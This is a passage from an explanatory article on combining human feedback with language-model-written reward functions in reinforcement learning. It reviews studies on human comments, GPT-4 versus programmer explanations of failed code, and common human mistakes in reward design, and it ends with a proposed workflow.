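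Ma and colleagues then showed two videos in random order to 20 students who had not worked on the project. One showed the humanoid trained with human comments, and the other showed the humanoid trained with the best reward from the automatic search. A large majority preferred the humanoid trained with human comments, although it ran a bit slower. Ma and colleagues also describe its gait as safer and more stable.

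A search that ranked the two humanoids by speed would have kept the one that most viewers liked less. The result is more convincing than Xie and colleagues' cases in one respect, because the people who judged the videos had not given the comments. But all 20 students compared the same two policies, so their votes don't show how often human comments would produce a better run if Ma and colleagues repeated the whole process. The students also judged by eye. Pushing both humanoids and counting the falls would test whether the new gait was safer.

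### Better explanations of the same failure

In those two studies, people judged what the robot should do. In the study by Olausson and colleagues, tests already defined the right answer, and people instead explained why a program had failed.

One study used 40 failed programs that GPT-4 had written for programming problems. Sixteen programmers wrote explanations of what was wrong, two per program, and GPT-4 also wrote two for each program. GPT-4 then attempted 25 repairs from each explanation, and a script ran the tests.

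| Difficulty | Repairs that passed with GPT-4's explanations | Repairs that passed with programmers' explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 42.6% | 62.2% |
| Interview | 19.3% | 45.7% |
| Competition | 3.7% | 14.7% |
| All | 33.3% | 52.6% |

Only 2 of the programmers' 80 explanations included blocks of code, so the programmers were not simply writing the repairs themselves. Their main advantage was probably accuracy. Olausson and colleagues judged 32 of GPT-4's 80 explanations to be clearly wrong, compared with 7 of the programmers'. If wrong explanations never led to working repairs, the success rate with the remaining explanations would be 56% for GPT-4 and 58% for the programmers, so accuracy alone could explain nearly the whole gap in overall success rates.

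The programmers also expressed doubt in 7 explanations, while GPT-4 never did. A wrong diagnosis stated without doubt may lead a model to change correct code.

Each programmer received a $15 gift card for about an hour's work, which comes to $3 per explanation. In 2026, Wang and colleagues paid about 2 cents for each model call that produced reward code. Olausson and colleagues did not record how long the programmers took, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the programmers' help was worth the time.

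The GPT-4 model dates from 2023, and newer models should explain failures better.

### Where people go wrong

People are much less reliable when they have to turn their wishes into numbers. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues studied how people with experience in reinforcement learning do this. The figure that 92% design rewards by trial and error comes from their survey, where it represents 22 of 24 respondents.

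Their main study gave 30 participants an hour to train an agent in a small grid-world game. Most were graduate students. The grid has food in one corner and water in another. The agent should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Participants had to choose four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. One of them chose these:

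| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

The best policy for this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though the numbers look sensible, with the highest reward for the best state and the lowest for the worst.

By a rough calculation, an agent can earn more by staying at the water than by walking to distant food. Suppose the food is 9 steps from the water, the longest distance on the smaller of the two grids in the study. Even if the agent arrives before it gets thirsty, it can eat for only about 10 steps, which earns 10 points. It earns 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 points on the walk there and loses 9 points walking back thirsty. The whole trip earns 3.7 points in 28 steps, or about 0.13 per step, while an agent that stays at the water, hungry but not thirsty, earns 0.3 per step.

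Sixteen of the 30 participants submitted a reward that had this kind of fault in at least one grid layout. Most of these faults appeared only when the food and water were far apart. With food and water in neighbouring corners, 25 of the 30 rewards were correct, so a participant who tested only that layout could easily have missed the problem.

This usually happened because participants ranked the four states by how good they seemed, as 83% described doing. Only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time. Every algorithm in the study could learn from a much simpler reward, 1 point for every step without hunger, but 97% of participants added something to it.

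Trial and error also led people to discard good rewards. Booth and colleagues looked at 22 participants who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked in at least the easy layouts. Fifteen had earlier tried a function that did much better than their final one with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant's final function scored 1,031 with one of these algorithms, while an earlier function scored 138,092.

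The same reward can work well with one training setup and badly with another. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions by the agent's success, then ranked them again after changing the discount factor or the learning rate, which controls how much the agent changes after each experience. The correlation between the old and new rankings was between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A person who watches a policy fail may therefore blame the reward when the training settings caused the failure. Ma and colleagues' automatic search has the same weakness, because it tests every reward with the same settings.

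Booth and colleagues studied one simple game, and their participants designed rewards instead of checking ones a model had written, so the study doesn't show how many faults people would find in GPT-4's code. But it suggests that a reviewer who only checks whether each number looks reasonable would approve the reward in the table.

People also can't specify what they haven't thought of. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) gives the example of a designer whose robot encounters lava, a type of ground she hadn't planned for. Her reward gives lava an arbitrary value, although she would have penalised it if she had considered it. She would recognise the mistake in a video, but only if the simulator contained lava.

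Some tools could help people find such cases. Booth and colleagues point to a 2021 method by He and Dragan that searches for environments in which a reward encourages the wrong behaviour and shows them to the designer. Newer systems such as TalkToAgent and RDA can explain what the agent did in a rollout. These explanations may be wrong too, so they are more useful for choosing which rollouts to watch than for deciding whether the behaviour is acceptable.

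### Dividing the work

None of these experiments gave people and an automatic system the same tasks and the same amount of time, so they can't show exactly how often a person should step in. They do support a reasonable division of labour:

1. **Before training, a person defines the task.** This includes what counts as success, what must not happen, and which measurements matter. Ma and colleagues suggest that people are good at choosing the measurements but less good at combining them into a reward, which fits the results of the grid-world study.
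2. **The model writes the code and chooses the numbers.** A script returns any traceback and reruns the person's tests after every revision. The tests should compare whole rollouts as well as single states, because that is how a reward for endless drinking shows up.
3. **The script reports each part of the success condition separately.** In Stack Cube, this would have shown that the robot had failed only to let go, without anyone watching a video.
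4. **After the first full training run, a person watches some rollouts.** These should include unusual starting scenes. The person describes what is wrong in plain words and leaves the weights to the model. If the behaviour is still wrong after a revision, someone should read the code and check the training settings.
5. **A person or a model turns each comment into a test.** For the Ant, the test could check that the top of the torso points upwards. If a model writes the test, the person should confirm it on one video of each orientation.

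The last step saves the most human time, because the viewer has to notice the Ant's orientation only once and a script can then check it in every later rollout.
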